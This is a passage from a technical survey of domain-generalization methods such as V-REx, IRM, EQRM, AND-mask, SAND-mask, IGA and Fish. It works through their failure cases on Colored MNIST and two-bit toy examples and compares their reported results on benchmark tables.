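Krueger and colleagues tested the claim about covariate shift on three variants of Colored MNIST. In each variant, the link between colour and label still changes across the training environments, and there is an added imbalance whose strength depends on a probability $p$. At $p=0$ the two training environments share no values of the feature that varies, and at $p=0.5$ the imbalance disappears. V-REx did better than IRM on all three variants with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRM.

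To check whether poor settings were the reason, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings for each value of $p$, varying network width, weight decay, learning rate, number of steps, penalty weight and when the penalty started. They counted a run as a success if its test accuracy was above 50% and below its training accuracy. The second condition excludes networks that learned to predict the opposite of colour. IRM never succeeded when the imbalance was strong.

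| Variant | Quantity that $p$ sets | $p$ | Successful settings, V-REx | Successful settings, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Share of digits 0 to 4 | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Digit imbalance | Share of digits 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 0 and 5 left out | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0% |
| Colour imbalance | Share of one of two shades of red and of green | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0% |

V-REx can therefore work where IRM does not, but it succeeded in only 2.0% of 340 settings, or about seven. Accuracy above 50% is also a weak standard, since shape alone allows 75%, and a user without test data could not tell which settings had met it. When the imbalance was mild, IRM succeeded more often than V-REx, which more often learned the reversed colour rule. Class imbalance also changes the label rate, so only the other two variants add pure covariate shift.

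### Environments with unequal noise

Suppose that in the two-bit example the shape bit contradicts the label in 20% of cases in the first environment and 30% in the second, while the colour bit does so in 30% of cases in the first and 20% in the second. At test time, shape is wrong 25% of the time and colour 90%.

| Rule | First environment | Second environment | Mean | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
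| Shape | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Colour | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| +1 only if both bits are +1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.575 |

All three rules have the same mean error, so V-REx prefers the mixed rule to shape for any positive $\lambda$. The mixed rule has a test error of 57.5%, compared with 25% for shape. Group DRO also chooses the mixed rule, because its worst training error is 25%, compared with 30% for the others.

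IRM does no better. When the bits agree, they match the label 90% of the time in both environments. A representation that records only whether both bits are +1, both are −1 or they disagree therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and it mixes the two bits in the same way. No method could succeed here, because swapping the environments swaps the roles of the bits, and nothing in the training data identifies which bit is shape.

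ERM can succeed where V-REx fails if shape is the better cue on average. If shape's training errors are changed to 0.10 and 0.20 and colour's stay at 0.30 and 0.20, ERM selects shape, with a mean error of 0.15. The mixed rule errs in 20% of cases in both environments, and V-REx selects it instead of shape when $\lambda$ exceeds $0.05/0.0025=20$. If shape errs 15% of the time at test and colour 90%, this raises the test error from 0.15 to 0.525. In the original two-bit example, V-REx needed a $\lambda$ above 80 to select shape, so no single weight selects shape in both cases.

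IRM has an advantage when the label is numerical. Extra mean-zero noise raises the risk of the causal predictor but does not change the average label for given causes, and IRM compares averages. Krueger and colleagues compared the methods on linear models designed by Arjovsky and colleagues, whose inputs include causes and effects of the label. They measured the mean squared error of the learned weights relative to the causal ones, which are zero for the effects. The table gives the results for the simplest versions, which have no hidden variables or scrambled inputs.

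| Noise that varies between environments | Weights on | IRM | REx | REx with the label variance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| Noise in the effects | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Noise in the label | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| Noise in the label | Effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

The failure follows from the risk formula for the model with one cause and one effect. If only the label noise $\sigma_Y^2$ varies, the risks are equal only when the term $(1-b)^2\sigma_Y^2$ is zero, so the effect's coefficient $b$ must be 1. The risk is then lowest at $a=0$, where the model ignores the cause. If the effect responds to the label with weight $w$ instead of 1, $b$ must be $1/w$, which is large when the response is weak. This may explain the error of 19.

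Suppose $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are both 1 and $\sigma_Y^2$ is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other. The predictor that uses only the effect has a risk of 1 in both environments, while the causal predictor has risks of 1 and 3. The first predictor is a good choice as long as the effect's own noise stays the same. If the variance of that noise rises to 10 while $\sigma_Y^2$ is 2, its risk is 10, compared with 4.67 for ERM and 2 for the causal predictor. Eastwood and colleagues add that if the noise in both the label and the effect varies freely, no linear predictor has equal risks.

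### Subtracting a noise level for each environment

An obvious repair is to subtract a noise baseline from each environment's risk and equalize the remainders. Krueger and colleagues used the variance of the label as the baseline. This reduced the large error on the effects but made the other weights much worse, even where the label noise was constant (last column of the table).

This is probably because the variance of the label includes the part that its causes explain. In the model with one cause and one effect, setting $b=0$ and subtracting the label variance $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_Y^2$ from the risk leaves $\big((a-1)^2-1\big)\sigma_1^2$. If $\sigma_1^2$ differs between environments, this is equal across them only at $a=0$ or $a=2$, whereas the correct value is $a=1$. Both values give a squared error of 1 in $a$, close to the measured errors of about 0.8 on the causes.

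A more natural baseline is the lowest risk that a model trained on that environment alone can reach. Subtracting it solves the example in which shape errs in 10% of cases in one environment and 20% in the other, because shape is the best rule in both and the remaining risk is zero. But in the original two-bit example, colour is the best rule in each training environment, so the subtraction removes the difference in risk that V-REx is supposed to penalize. The right baseline is the noise that remains given the invariant features, and computing it requires knowing which features are invariant. If two people independently label the same examples at each hospital, their rate of disagreement can help estimate the label noise without relying on a model.

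### Control tasks and company data

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, covariate shift and unequal noise arise naturally because the agent's behaviour and chance events determine which situations it sees. Krueger and colleagues modified tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical control problems. The agent received a noisy copy of the system's state and one or two noise-free state variables, which were multiplied by 1 or 2 in the training environments and by 3 at test. The noise-free variables predict rewards better than the noisy copy, but their relation to the reward changes with the multiplier.

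Krueger and colleagues chose the penalty weight and its starting time on a pole-balancing task, then ran each method ten times on two other tasks, walking and spinning an object with a finger. V-REx outperformed IRM and ERM on both. Tuning on a separate task makes this evidence cleaner than the first Colored MNIST results. However, the test environment extends the change between the training environments in the same direction, which is the situation V-REx is designed for.

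The gains disappeared on company data. Krueger and colleagues used 37 financial indicators to predict whether a company's value would rise or fall the following year, treating each year from 2014 to 2018 as an environment. Averaged over the 20 ways to choose three years for training, one for validation and one for testing, accuracy was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for V-REx, with an uncertainty of about five points. IRM and V-REx made nearly the same predictions.

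### Whether a few environments justify extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues argue that new environments will usually lie outside the mixtures of the old ones. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional solid lies near its surface, so a new point almost always falls outside the convex hull of the earlier points. If hospitals differ in many attributes, a new hospital is unlikely to be a mixture of known ones. But for the same geometric reason, it will probably also lie off the plane that three known hospitals span, and extrapolating from those three can only reach points on that plane.

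*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) examines the common belief that ERM can interpolate but not extrapolate. In a single round, both group DRO and MM-REx reduce to a worst case over a short list of weightings, so this formulation does not explain why extrapolation should be harder. The paper therefore studies a repeated game. In each round the learner chooses parameters, an adversary chooses weights on the environments, and the learner's loss is the weighted risk. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. The risk in each environment is assumed to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with some minimum curvature.

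If the weights are non-negative, the total regret of any method after $T$ rounds grows at least in proportion to $\log T$, even if the method knows the full list of environments in advance. ERM on all the environments seen so far achieves this rate, so its average regret per round falls towards zero.

If the weights may be slightly negative, an adversary that responds to each of the learner's moves can keep the average regret from shrinking. Take a model with one parameter $\beta$ and two environments with risks $\beta^2$ and $\beta^4+\tfrac12\beta^2$. With weights of 2 and −1, the combined risk is $1.5\beta^2-\beta^4$, which is positive for small nonzero $\beta$ and falls without limit as $|\beta|$ grows. The adversary uses this combination whenever the learner plays $|\beta|<1$ and the first environment's risk, $\beta^2$, otherwise. The learner's loss is never negative, but in hindsight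 some fixed $\beta$ would have done much better. If the adversary must fix its sequence of combinations in advance, total regret over $T$ rounds can grow as slowly as $\sqrt T$. A version of ERM with random noise in its objective reaches this rate, but Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that making regret grow more slowly than $T$ is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it in general.

At $\beta=2$ the combined risk in the example is −10, although squared error cannot be negative in any real environment. The difficulty comes partly from weightings that correspond to no possible hospital. Rosenfeld and colleagues apply the weights to the risks and leave open which model of extrapolation is most useful.

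Their results show that negative weights alone give no general advantage over ERM, so any advantage must come from further assumptions about the environments. In the two-bit example, the assumptions are that shape's error rate stays fixed and that colour's keeps moving along the same line. The results do not show that V-REx is worse than ERM on one new environment, because the learner in the game retrains after every round, whereas someone with data from three hospitals trains once and deploys.

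### Minimizing a quantile of the risk

Eastwood and colleagues make a different assumption, namely that training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution over environments. A model's risk is then a random variable. Quantile risk minimization minimizes the level that this risk stays below with a chosen probability $\tau$ (Eastwood and colleagues write $\alpha$). At $\tau=0.5$ this is the median risk over environments, and at $\tau=1$ it is the worst case. Their algorithm, EQRM, repeats four steps:

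1. Compute the average loss in each training environment.
2. Fit a smooth distribution to these $m$ risks, either a single normal curve or the average of $m$ normal curves, one centred on each risk.
3. Find the $\tau$-quantile of the fitted distribution.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers this quantile.

When EQRM fits a single normal curve to the training risks, the $\tau$-quantile is $\bar R+\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\,\hat s$, where $\bar R$ is the mean of the risks and $\hat s$ is their sample standard deviation. Apart from the divisor in $\hat s$, this is the RVP objective of Xie and colleagues with $\lambda=\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. The fitted curve extends beyond the largest training risk, so as $\tau$ approaches 1 the quantile grows without limit unless the risks are equal. In that limit, EQRM has the same solution as V-REx with a very large $\lambda$.

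For the colour rule in the two-bit example, $\bar R=0.15$ and $\hat s=0.071$, so the shape rule has the lower quantile once $\tau$ exceeds 0.92. When the shape rule is wrong in 10% and 20% of cases, EQRM selects the mixed rule instead of the shape rule once $\tau$ exceeds 0.76. No value of $\tau$ selects the shape rule in both examples, so EQRM has the same weakness as V-REx under unequal noise.

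The test environment of Colored MNIST is also far outside what the assumption about random draws allows, because the colour rule's error there is more than ten standard deviations above its training mean. To get the model to learn shape, Eastwood and colleagues searched values of $\tau$ between $1-e^{-100}$ and $1-e^{-1000}$, which multiply $\hat s$ by about 14 to 45, and selected the setting on test-domain data. With ERM pretraining, EQRM reached 71.4% test accuracy, about the same as V-REx. At these values, $\tau$ works in practice as a penalty weight and no longer as a probability.

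The method is easier to interpret when there are many environments. iWildCam contains pictures from 243 camera traps for training and 48 for testing. The table shows how the risk was distributed over the test cameras.

| Method | Mean risk | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
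| EQRM, τ = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, τ = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, τ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Large values of $\tau$ lowered the upper quantiles, as intended, but they also lowered the mean and the median. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras are harder than randomly drawn ones would be. The comparison doesn't include V-REx, so it cannot show whether the quantile itself matters or whether any penalty on the spread of the risks would work as well.

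On OGB-MolPCBA, a molecular dataset with 44,930 training environments, ERM had the lowest mean risk, 0.051 compared with 0.053 for EQRM at $\tau=0.99$. However, its risk on the worst test environment was 16.04, compared with 7.16 for EQRM. The published quantiles for IRM and group DRO on this dataset are identical to those for iWildCam, presumably by mistake, so they cannot be used for comparison.

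With few environments, $\tau$ still controls how cautious the method is, but it does not give a reliable probability. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of examples in each grow. They suggest training on data from 100 randomly sampled US hospitals, then deploying the model in all US hospitals. They concede that real environments are rarely independent draws, since hospitals share funders and suppliers.

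### Matching whole distributions of losses

V-REx compares only the average loss in each environment, and two environments can have the same average by coincidence, for example if one has many small errors and the other a few large ones. Comparing the whole distribution of losses would detect this. Invariant causal prediction already requires the residuals of a regression to have the same distribution in every environment. This stricter requirement adds nothing in the two-bit example under 0-1 loss, because the mean of a loss that is always 0 or 1 determines its distribution.

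Matching the whole distribution of residuals across environments, instead of only the risks, does not solve the problem of unequal noise. Suppose the target has one cause and one effect, and the label noise differs between environments. The causal predictor's residuals then have a different spread in each environment. The residuals of the predictor that copies the effect consist only of the effect's own noise, which has the same distribution everywhere, so matching distributions would select the effect, as matching risks does.

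## Using agreement between environment gradients: masking, alignment and inner products

Two environments can have equal risks even though raising a particular weight lowers the loss in one and raises it in the other. The gradients show this difference because they have one component per weight, whereas each risk is a single number. AND-mask, SAND-mask, IGA and Fish favour agreement between the mean gradients of the environments, $G_e(\theta)=\nabla R_e(\theta)$. ERM follows the average of these gradients, $\bar G$.

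### Patchwork solutions and the inconsistency score

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, argue that averaging gradients discards useful information. The average includes every pattern that lowers the loss, whether in one environment or in all of them. Training can therefore end at a "patchwork" solution, which combines several rules that each work in one environment. Their example is two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with red arrows printed over the solutions and the other with handwritten answers. A student can solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and reading the handwriting, but will fail with a third book that has neither. The student could have learned chess from either book alone, but could not have learned the handwriting trick from the first.

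The inconsistency score measures how much a solution depends on pooling. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at which training on the pooled data converged. Let $N^{\epsilon}_{e}$ be the set of weights reachable from $\theta^*$ along a path on which $R_e$ stays within $\epsilon$ of $R_e(\theta^*)$. As far as environment $e$ is concerned, all these weights are about equally good. The score is the largest difference that another environment reveals among them:

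$$\mathcal{I}^{\epsilon}(\theta^*)=\max_{e,e'}\;\max_{\theta\in N^{\epsilon}_{e}}\big|R_{e'}(\theta)-R_e(\theta^*)\big|.$$

This is Ramé and colleagues' restatement. The original formula has $R_e(\theta)$ in place of $R_e(\theta^*)$, which changes the score by at most $\epsilon$.

A network with two hidden neurons can fit a staircase function on the interval from 0 to 1 almost perfectly. Suppose environment A contains the inputs below 0.5 and environment B contains the rest. Changing the output weight of the second neuron from 1 to −0.5 hardly affects the loss in A but greatly raises it in B. The original solution therefore has a high inconsistency score, although its loss is low in both environments.

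The score has a simple form if both environments have zero loss at $\theta^*$ and each loss is a quadratic bowl whose axes line up with the weights. Let $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$ be the curvatures along weight $i$. Moving weight $i$ until the loss in A reaches $\epsilon$ raises the loss in B to $\epsilon\,h_i^B/h_i^A$. The score is therefore $\epsilon$ times the largest ratio, over all weights, of one environment's curvature to the other's. If the weight with the largest ratio has curvatures of 0.05 and 1, the score is $20\epsilon$.

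Gradient descent on the average loss changes such a weight at a rate set by the arithmetic mean of the curvatures, 0.525. The geometric mean is 0.22, so using it instead would slow training in directions where the environments disagree. But a geometric mean of gradients is undefined when their signs differ, and a zero gradient in one environment stops all movement. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale each component, which would cancel most of the slowdown. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary average and use only the signs to decide which components to apply.

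### The AND-mask

The AND-mask updates weight $j$ only if enough environments agree on the sign of its gradient:

$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\eta\,M_j\,\bar G_j,\qquad M_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\big|\sum_e\operatorname{sign}(G_{e,j})\big|\ge\tau m,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0$ this is ERM. At $\tau=1$ all $m$ environments have to agree, and with ten environments and $\tau=0.6$, at least eight do. Because the mask often removes many components, Parascandolo and colleagues sometimes scale up the remaining ones in each layer to compensate.

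The mask removes noise well when there are many environments. If the gradients are pure noise with random signs, all $m$ signs agree with probability $2^{1-m}$. This is 0.2% for ten environments, but 25% for three and 50% for two. Many datasets have only two or three environments.

A linear model on the two-bit example shows what the mask misses. Let the prediction be $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, with a shape weight $w_1$ and a colour weight $w_2$. The loss here is the full squared error, twice the loss in the earlier calculation. Write $c_e=1-2\beta_e$ for the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.8 and 0.6 in training and −0.8 at test. Then

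$$R_e=1-w_1-2c_ew_2+w_1^2+w_2^2+c_ew_1w_2,$$

$$G_e=\big(2w_1+c_ew_2-1,\;\;2w_2+c_ew_1-2c_e\big).$$

At zero weights the two gradients are (−1, −1.6) and (−1, −1.2). Their signs agree in both components, so the mask blocks neither. With $\tau=1$ and small steps, masked descent raises both weights until the colour gradient changes sign in the second environment. It stops there, while ERM continues to the minimum of the average loss.

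| Training | Shape weight | Colour weight | Squared error at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1.97 |
| AND-mask, starting from (0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.75 |
| AND-mask, starting from (1, 1) | 0.31 | 0.62 | 2.01 |
| AND-mask, starting from (0.5, 0) | 0.35 | 0.49 | 1.67 |
| Best predictor from shape alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |

In every trained model the colour weight is larger than the shape weight, so the sign of the prediction follows colour and is wrong 90% of the time at test. This happens even when training starts from the best shape predictor, (0.5, 0). The colour gradients there are −1.2 and −0.9, and they pass through the mask.

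The mask reacts to gradients with opposite signs, but in this example colour helps in both training environments, though less in one. Adding a third environment with $\beta_e\ge0.5$, where colour is useless or misleading, would make the mask block the colour weight from the first step, and training from zero would end at exactly (0.5, 0). Group DRO needs a less extreme environment, since it favours shape as soon as one environment has $\beta_e$ above 0.25.

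### The AND-mask experiments

Parascandolo and colleagues tested the mask on a synthetic memorization task with 32 environments of 1,280 examples each. Each input has 34 dimensions. Two of them place the point on one of two interlocked spirals, and the spiral determines the label in every environment. The other 32 contain a shortcut, a random vector specific to the environment whose sign depends on the class. A linear boundary on the shortcut dimensions separates the two classes perfectly, even in the pooled data. The test inputs have random values in those dimensions, so a model that relies on the shortcuts performs at chance.

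The experiment compared fully connected networks trained with dropout, L1 and L2 penalties, batch normalization, IRM, the domain-adversarial method DANN and the AND-mask. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, and it did so most reliably with an L1 or L2 penalty. The standard regularizers and DANN did no better than chance. In a separate experiment, a network without the mask began to learn the spirals only when it had data from 1,024 environments.

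The search for settings used test accuracy, since it stopped any trial that had fitted the training data but scored below 60% on the test data. A later comparison in *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this matters. With 16 environments and settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, the AND-mask reached 88.0%, IRM 54.7% and ERM 45.8%. With settings chosen on test data, the AND-mask reached 97.3% and ERM 94.2%. ERM can learn the spirals under some settings, and the mask's main advantage is that a user can find good settings without test data.

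The mask also works without environment labels if each example is treated as its own environment. Parascandolo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with all the labels replaced by random ones. Without the mask, the network memorized the random labels. A mask with a small positive threshold prevented this, because randomly labeled examples share no pattern and their gradients mostly disagree. With the true labels, the masked network still learned and generalized.

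In another test they randomized a quarter of the labels. The best threshold was 0.2, which requires 48 of the 80 examples in a batch to agree. The masked network fit few of the wrong labels, and its test accuracy kept improving slowly, while the ordinary network's peaked and then fell.

Their last experiment used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. A network learned to imitate a strong player from 1,000 game states in each of 64 levels. Computing a separate gradient for every level was slow in standard software, so they tracked the average sign of each gradient component over successive batches from different levels and masked components with inconsistent signs. They ran 1,024 trials of each method and again chose the ten best by loss on the test levels, which were new to the network. Among these trials, the masked version had a lower loss on those levels. They say the AND-mask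 is unlikely to be practical for every application.

### Dead zones and the SAND-mask

Shahtalebi and colleagues object that the mask creates dead zones, regions where the gradient signs disagree and the weights stop moving. With $m$ environments there are $2^m$ combinations of signs, and at $\tau=1$ the mask passes only two of them. In the two-bit example with a shape weight of 0.3, the colour weight has a dead zone from 0.51 to 0.68. Descent from below stops near the lower end, and descent from above can stop anywhere inside, depending on the path. The AND-mask's guarantee does not rule this out, because it ensures only that the masked gradient becomes small, which is true everywhere in a dead zone.

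They repeated the spirals task with 20 random seeds. The AND-mask failed to solve the task without momentum, which keeps weights moving in the direction of earlier steps, so they infer that momentum normally carries the weights across the dead zones. Accuracy also fell when they added noise to the spiral coordinates, and it depended on the initial weights. They attribute the sensitivity to noise to the sign function, which counts a tiny gradient the same as a large one.

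Their remedy, the smoothed AND-mask or SAND-mask, replaces the yes-or-no mask with a number between 0 and 1:

$$M_j=\max\Big(0,\;\tanh\Big[\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}\Big(\Big|\frac1m\sum_e\operatorname{sign}(G_{e,j})\Big|-\tau\Big)\Big]\Big),\qquad \sigma_j^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_e(G_{e,j})}{\bar G_j^{\,2}}.$$

When the gradients have similar sizes, $\sigma_j^2$ is small and $M_j$ is close to 1. When the sizes differ, the update shrinks even if the signs agree. The threshold $\tau$ must be below 1, because at $\tau=1$ the bracket is never positive and no parameters are updated.

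The SAND-mask does not help in the two-bit example. At zero weights the colour gradients, −1.6 and −1.2, differ little relative to their average, so with $\tau=0.9$ the SAND-mask passes more than 98% of the colour update. The updates shrink as the colour weight approaches 0.51, and they still stop when the signs differ. With only two environments, the average sign has absolute value 0 or 1, so at any positive threshold the SAND-mask has the same dead zones as a strict AND-mask. It can shrink the dead zones only when there are more than two environments.

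On the spirals, the SAND-mask did worse than the method it was meant to improve. It reached 49.2% with settings chosen on training environments and 91.1% with settings chosen on test data. Shahtalebi and colleagues report this result and say it needs more study. They also point out that both masks filter updates but add nothing to the objective, so training continues to reduce the loss even after the model has found an invariant solution. Masked descent from (0.5, 0) behaves this way.

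### IGA: penalizing the variance of the gradients

Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA) puts the disagreement into the objective. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, minimize

$$\frac1m\sum_e R_e\big(\theta-\eta\bar G(\theta)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_e\big\|G_e(\theta)-\bar G(\theta)\big\|^2.$$

The first term is the mean risk after one further gradient step of size $\eta$, and the model used at test time includes this look-ahead step. The second term is the variance of the environment gradients, summed over all weights. The look-ahead step comes from the derivation, in which one gradient step on an environment's data represents adapting the model to that environment. If these steps lead to nearly the same model for every environment, the prediction does not depend on the environment.

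In the linear two-bit model, the gradients of the two training environments differ by $0.2\,(w_2,\;w_1-2)$, so the penalty is

$$0.01\,\big[(w_1-2)^2+w_2^2\big].$$

The penalty is zero only at a colour weight of 0 and a shape weight of 2, four times the best shape weight. The risk there is 3 in every environment, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero. The best shape predictor has a penalty of 0.0225, not much below the ERM solution's 0.033.

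The cause is the label noise. The gradient for the colour weight is −2 times the average product of the colour bit and the prediction error. Even the best shape predictor makes errors that correlate with the label. Colour is a noisy copy of the label, so it correlates with these errors too, more strongly at $\beta_e=0.1$ than at $\beta_e=0.2$. The gradients for the unused colour weight therefore differ between environments. They match only when the shape weight is $1/(1-2\alpha)$, where the errors no longer correlate with the label. Without label noise ($\alpha=0$), this equals the best weight, 1. At $\alpha=0.25$ it is 2, while the best weight is 0.5.

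Koyama and Yamaguchi work through a regression whose penalty is also zero only at weights (2, 0). A look-ahead step with $\eta=0.5$ moves these weights to the correct answer, (1, 0). The step also fixes the two-bit example, where the mean gradient at (2, 0) is (3, 0), so $\eta=0.5$ gives (0.5, 0), the best shape predictor. With $\eta=0.1$ the shape weight would be 1.7, so $\eta$ has to be tuned too.

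Removing the look-ahead step gives the simple form in which Ramé and colleagues summarize IGA. With this penalty, the shape weight still becomes larger than the colour weight once $\lambda$ exceeds 10, and the test error rate falls from 90% to 25%. But the squared error at test never falls below 1.21. The model then picks the better class but is badly overconfident.

A neural network may avoid the problem. Suppose colour reaches the output through two weights in sequence, so that $w_2=ab$. If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, the gradients with respect to both are zero in every environment, and the penalty is zero at the best shape predictor. Whether the IGA penalty is zero therefore depends on how the model is parameterised as well as on its predictions. IRMv1 does not have this problem, because its penalty is zero for the best shape predictor.

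Small batches distort this penalty more severely than they distort the V-REx penalty. For the best shape predictor, sampling noise adds $2.4/n$ on average with $n$ examples per environment. This is more than three times the true penalty of 0.0225 at $n=32$, and equals it at about $n=108$. Koyama and Yamaguchi trained on full batches for this reason. They could not train a good invariant predictor with smaller batches, so they could not apply IGA to datasets as large as CIFAR-10.

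On Colored MNIST, IGA's lowest accuracy over the training and test environments was 62.0%, compared with 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. A variant of the dataset adds a blue channel, switched on or off, that determines whether the label noise reverses 25% or 75% of the labels. Shape alone gives only 25% accuracy in the worst environment, while shape and the blue channel together allow 75%. IGA reached 59.4%, which requires using the blue channel, compared with 43.0% for IRM and 17.6% for ERM. Accuracy stopped improving at a penalty weight of about 10,000.

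They also ran IGA and the AND-mask on a set of small linear tasks. On two of them, with five training environments, the AND-mask had test errors of 0.00 and 0.01. When the inputs were a full-rank mixture of the original features, its errors rose to 0.46 and 0.50. The mask works on single weights, so it needs a separate weight for each feature. The variance of the gradients is a sum of squared lengths, which does not change when the weights are rotated. IGA's errors were 0.00 and 0.36 before mixing and 0.00 and 0.35 after. ERM did about as well, with 0.00 and 0.37 before and 0.03 and 0.36 after, so these two tasks are stronger evidence against masking than for IGA.

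### Fish: rewarding the inner product

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward the inner product of the environment gradients. A positive inner product means that a small step that lowers the loss in one environment also lowers it in the other. For two environments, their objective is

$$\bar R(\theta)-\gamma\,G_1(\theta)\cdot G_2(\theta).$$

With more environments, the reward is the average inner product over all pairs. The sum over pairs follows from $\|\sum_eG_e\|^2-\sum_e\|G_e\|^2$, so there is no need to compute each inner product separately.

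The inner product is closely related to the variance that IGA penalizes. For two environments,

$$G_1\cdot G_2=\|\bar G\|^2-\tfrac14\|G_1-G_2\|^2.$$

The last term is IGA's penalty. The other term rewards a large mean gradient, and the mean gradient is large where the model fits badly. In the linear two-bit model, the objective has a minimum only if $\gamma$ is below 0.185. Above that, the reward for large gradients outweighs the loss, and the weights can grow without limit. For every $\gamma$ below 0.185, the colour weight at the minimum is larger than the shape weight, so the model still follows colour. When Shi and colleagues optimized this objective directly, they divided the gradients by their lengths to keep them from exploding.

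Direct optimization also needs second derivatives, since the inner product already contains first derivatives. Their algorithm, Fish, avoids them by taking ordinary gradient steps in sequence:

```
repeat for each iteration:
    copy = weights
    for each environment e, in random order:
        draw a batch from environment e
        copy = copy - eta * (gradient of the batch loss at copy)
    weights = weights + kappa * (copy - weights)
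```

A Taylor expansion shows why this works. With two environments, the first step moves the copy by $-\eta G_1$. The second step uses the gradient at the new point, which is approximately

$$G_2(\theta-\eta G_1)\approx G_2-\eta H_2G_1,$$

where $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R_2$. The total displacement is therefore $-\eta(G_1+G_2)+\eta^2H_2G_1$. In the other order, the last term is $\eta^2H_1G_2$. By the product rule, $H_2G_1+H_1G_2$ is the gradient of $G_1\cdot G_2$, so on average over the two orders

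$$\mathbb{E}[\text{copy}-\theta]\approx-\eta\,(G_1+G_2)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla(G_1\cdot G_2).$$

The first term is an ERM step, and the second increases the inner product between gradients from different environments. The copy must visit different environments in sequence, because if all the batches in a loop came from one environment, the second term would only increase agreement between gradients within that environment.

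In the linear two-bit model, starting from zero weights with $\eta=0.1$, two steps computed at the same point would move the weights to (0.200, 0.280). Fish moves them to (0.170, 0.248) or (0.170, 0.242), depending on the order of the environments. The average, (0.170, 0.245), is what the formula predicts. The correction shortens the shape step by 15% and the colour step by only 12.5%, so here it does not discourage colour relative to shape.

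For two environments, the formula corresponds to $\gamma=\eta/4$. A smaller step size makes the approximation more accurate but weakens the reward, and Fish has no separate setting for the reward's strength. Shi and colleagues derived a smoothed version with an adjustable weight and found that changing the weight made little difference in practice.

Fish computes one gradient per environment in each iteration, as ERM would on the same batches, but it must compute them one after another and store a second copy of the weights. In experiments, it ran about ten times faster than direct optimization. When there were many environments, Fish used only five or ten per iteration, and on several large datasets it started from a network already trained with ERM. Batches from different environments are independent, so noise does not bias the inner product of their gradients, and Fish does not need the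 full batches that IGA does.

### The Fish experiments

The first test is a linear problem with four binary features. One feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain. Each domain also has its own feature, which predicts the label better there and is always zero elsewhere. ERM reached 97% accuracy on the two training domains and 57% on the third. Fish reached 93% on all three domains and gave the largest weight to the shared feature.

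Shi and colleagues use this example to criticize IGA. A linear model can be optimal in both training domains at once. Both gradients are then zero, so IGA's penalty cannot move the model away from the ERM solution. But every step in Fish's inner loop is then zero too, at least with full batches, so Fish must have reached a different solution because of the path it took or because training ended early. Its weights were much smaller than ERM's (0.4 on the shared feature, compared with 2.8), which suggests that training ended early.

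Their second test, CdSprites-N, consists of white squares and ovals that they coloured. Each of the $N$ training domains has two colours of its own, one for squares and one for ovals. In the test data, each shape gets a random colour from all $2N$. They trained the same network with ERM, direct optimization of the inner product and Fish, and averaged five runs for each value of $N$ between 5 and 50.

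All three methods reached 100% training accuracy at every $N$. Fish and direct optimization exceeded 90% test accuracy from $N=10$ and came close to 100% from $N=20$. ERM stayed near chance up to $N=20$ and reached 95% only from $N=40$, presumably because memorizing a separate rule for each colour had by then become harder than learning shape.

Two controls show that the environment labels matter. At $N=10$, Fish reached 100%, but it reached only 50% when the batches in its inner loop mixed examples from all domains at random. Reptile, an older algorithm that runs the same inner loop but draws all its batches from one domain, stayed at 50% for every $N$. During training at $N=15$, the normalized inner product between the domains' gradients rose under Fish and stayed level under ERM.

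### Covariate and concept shift

Under pure covariate shift, a model that can represent $P(Y\mid X)$ has zero gradients in every environment at the optimum, so none of these methods moves the model away from it. IRM's penalty vanishes there for the same reason. The methods can still affect which solution training finds when several fit the training data equally well.

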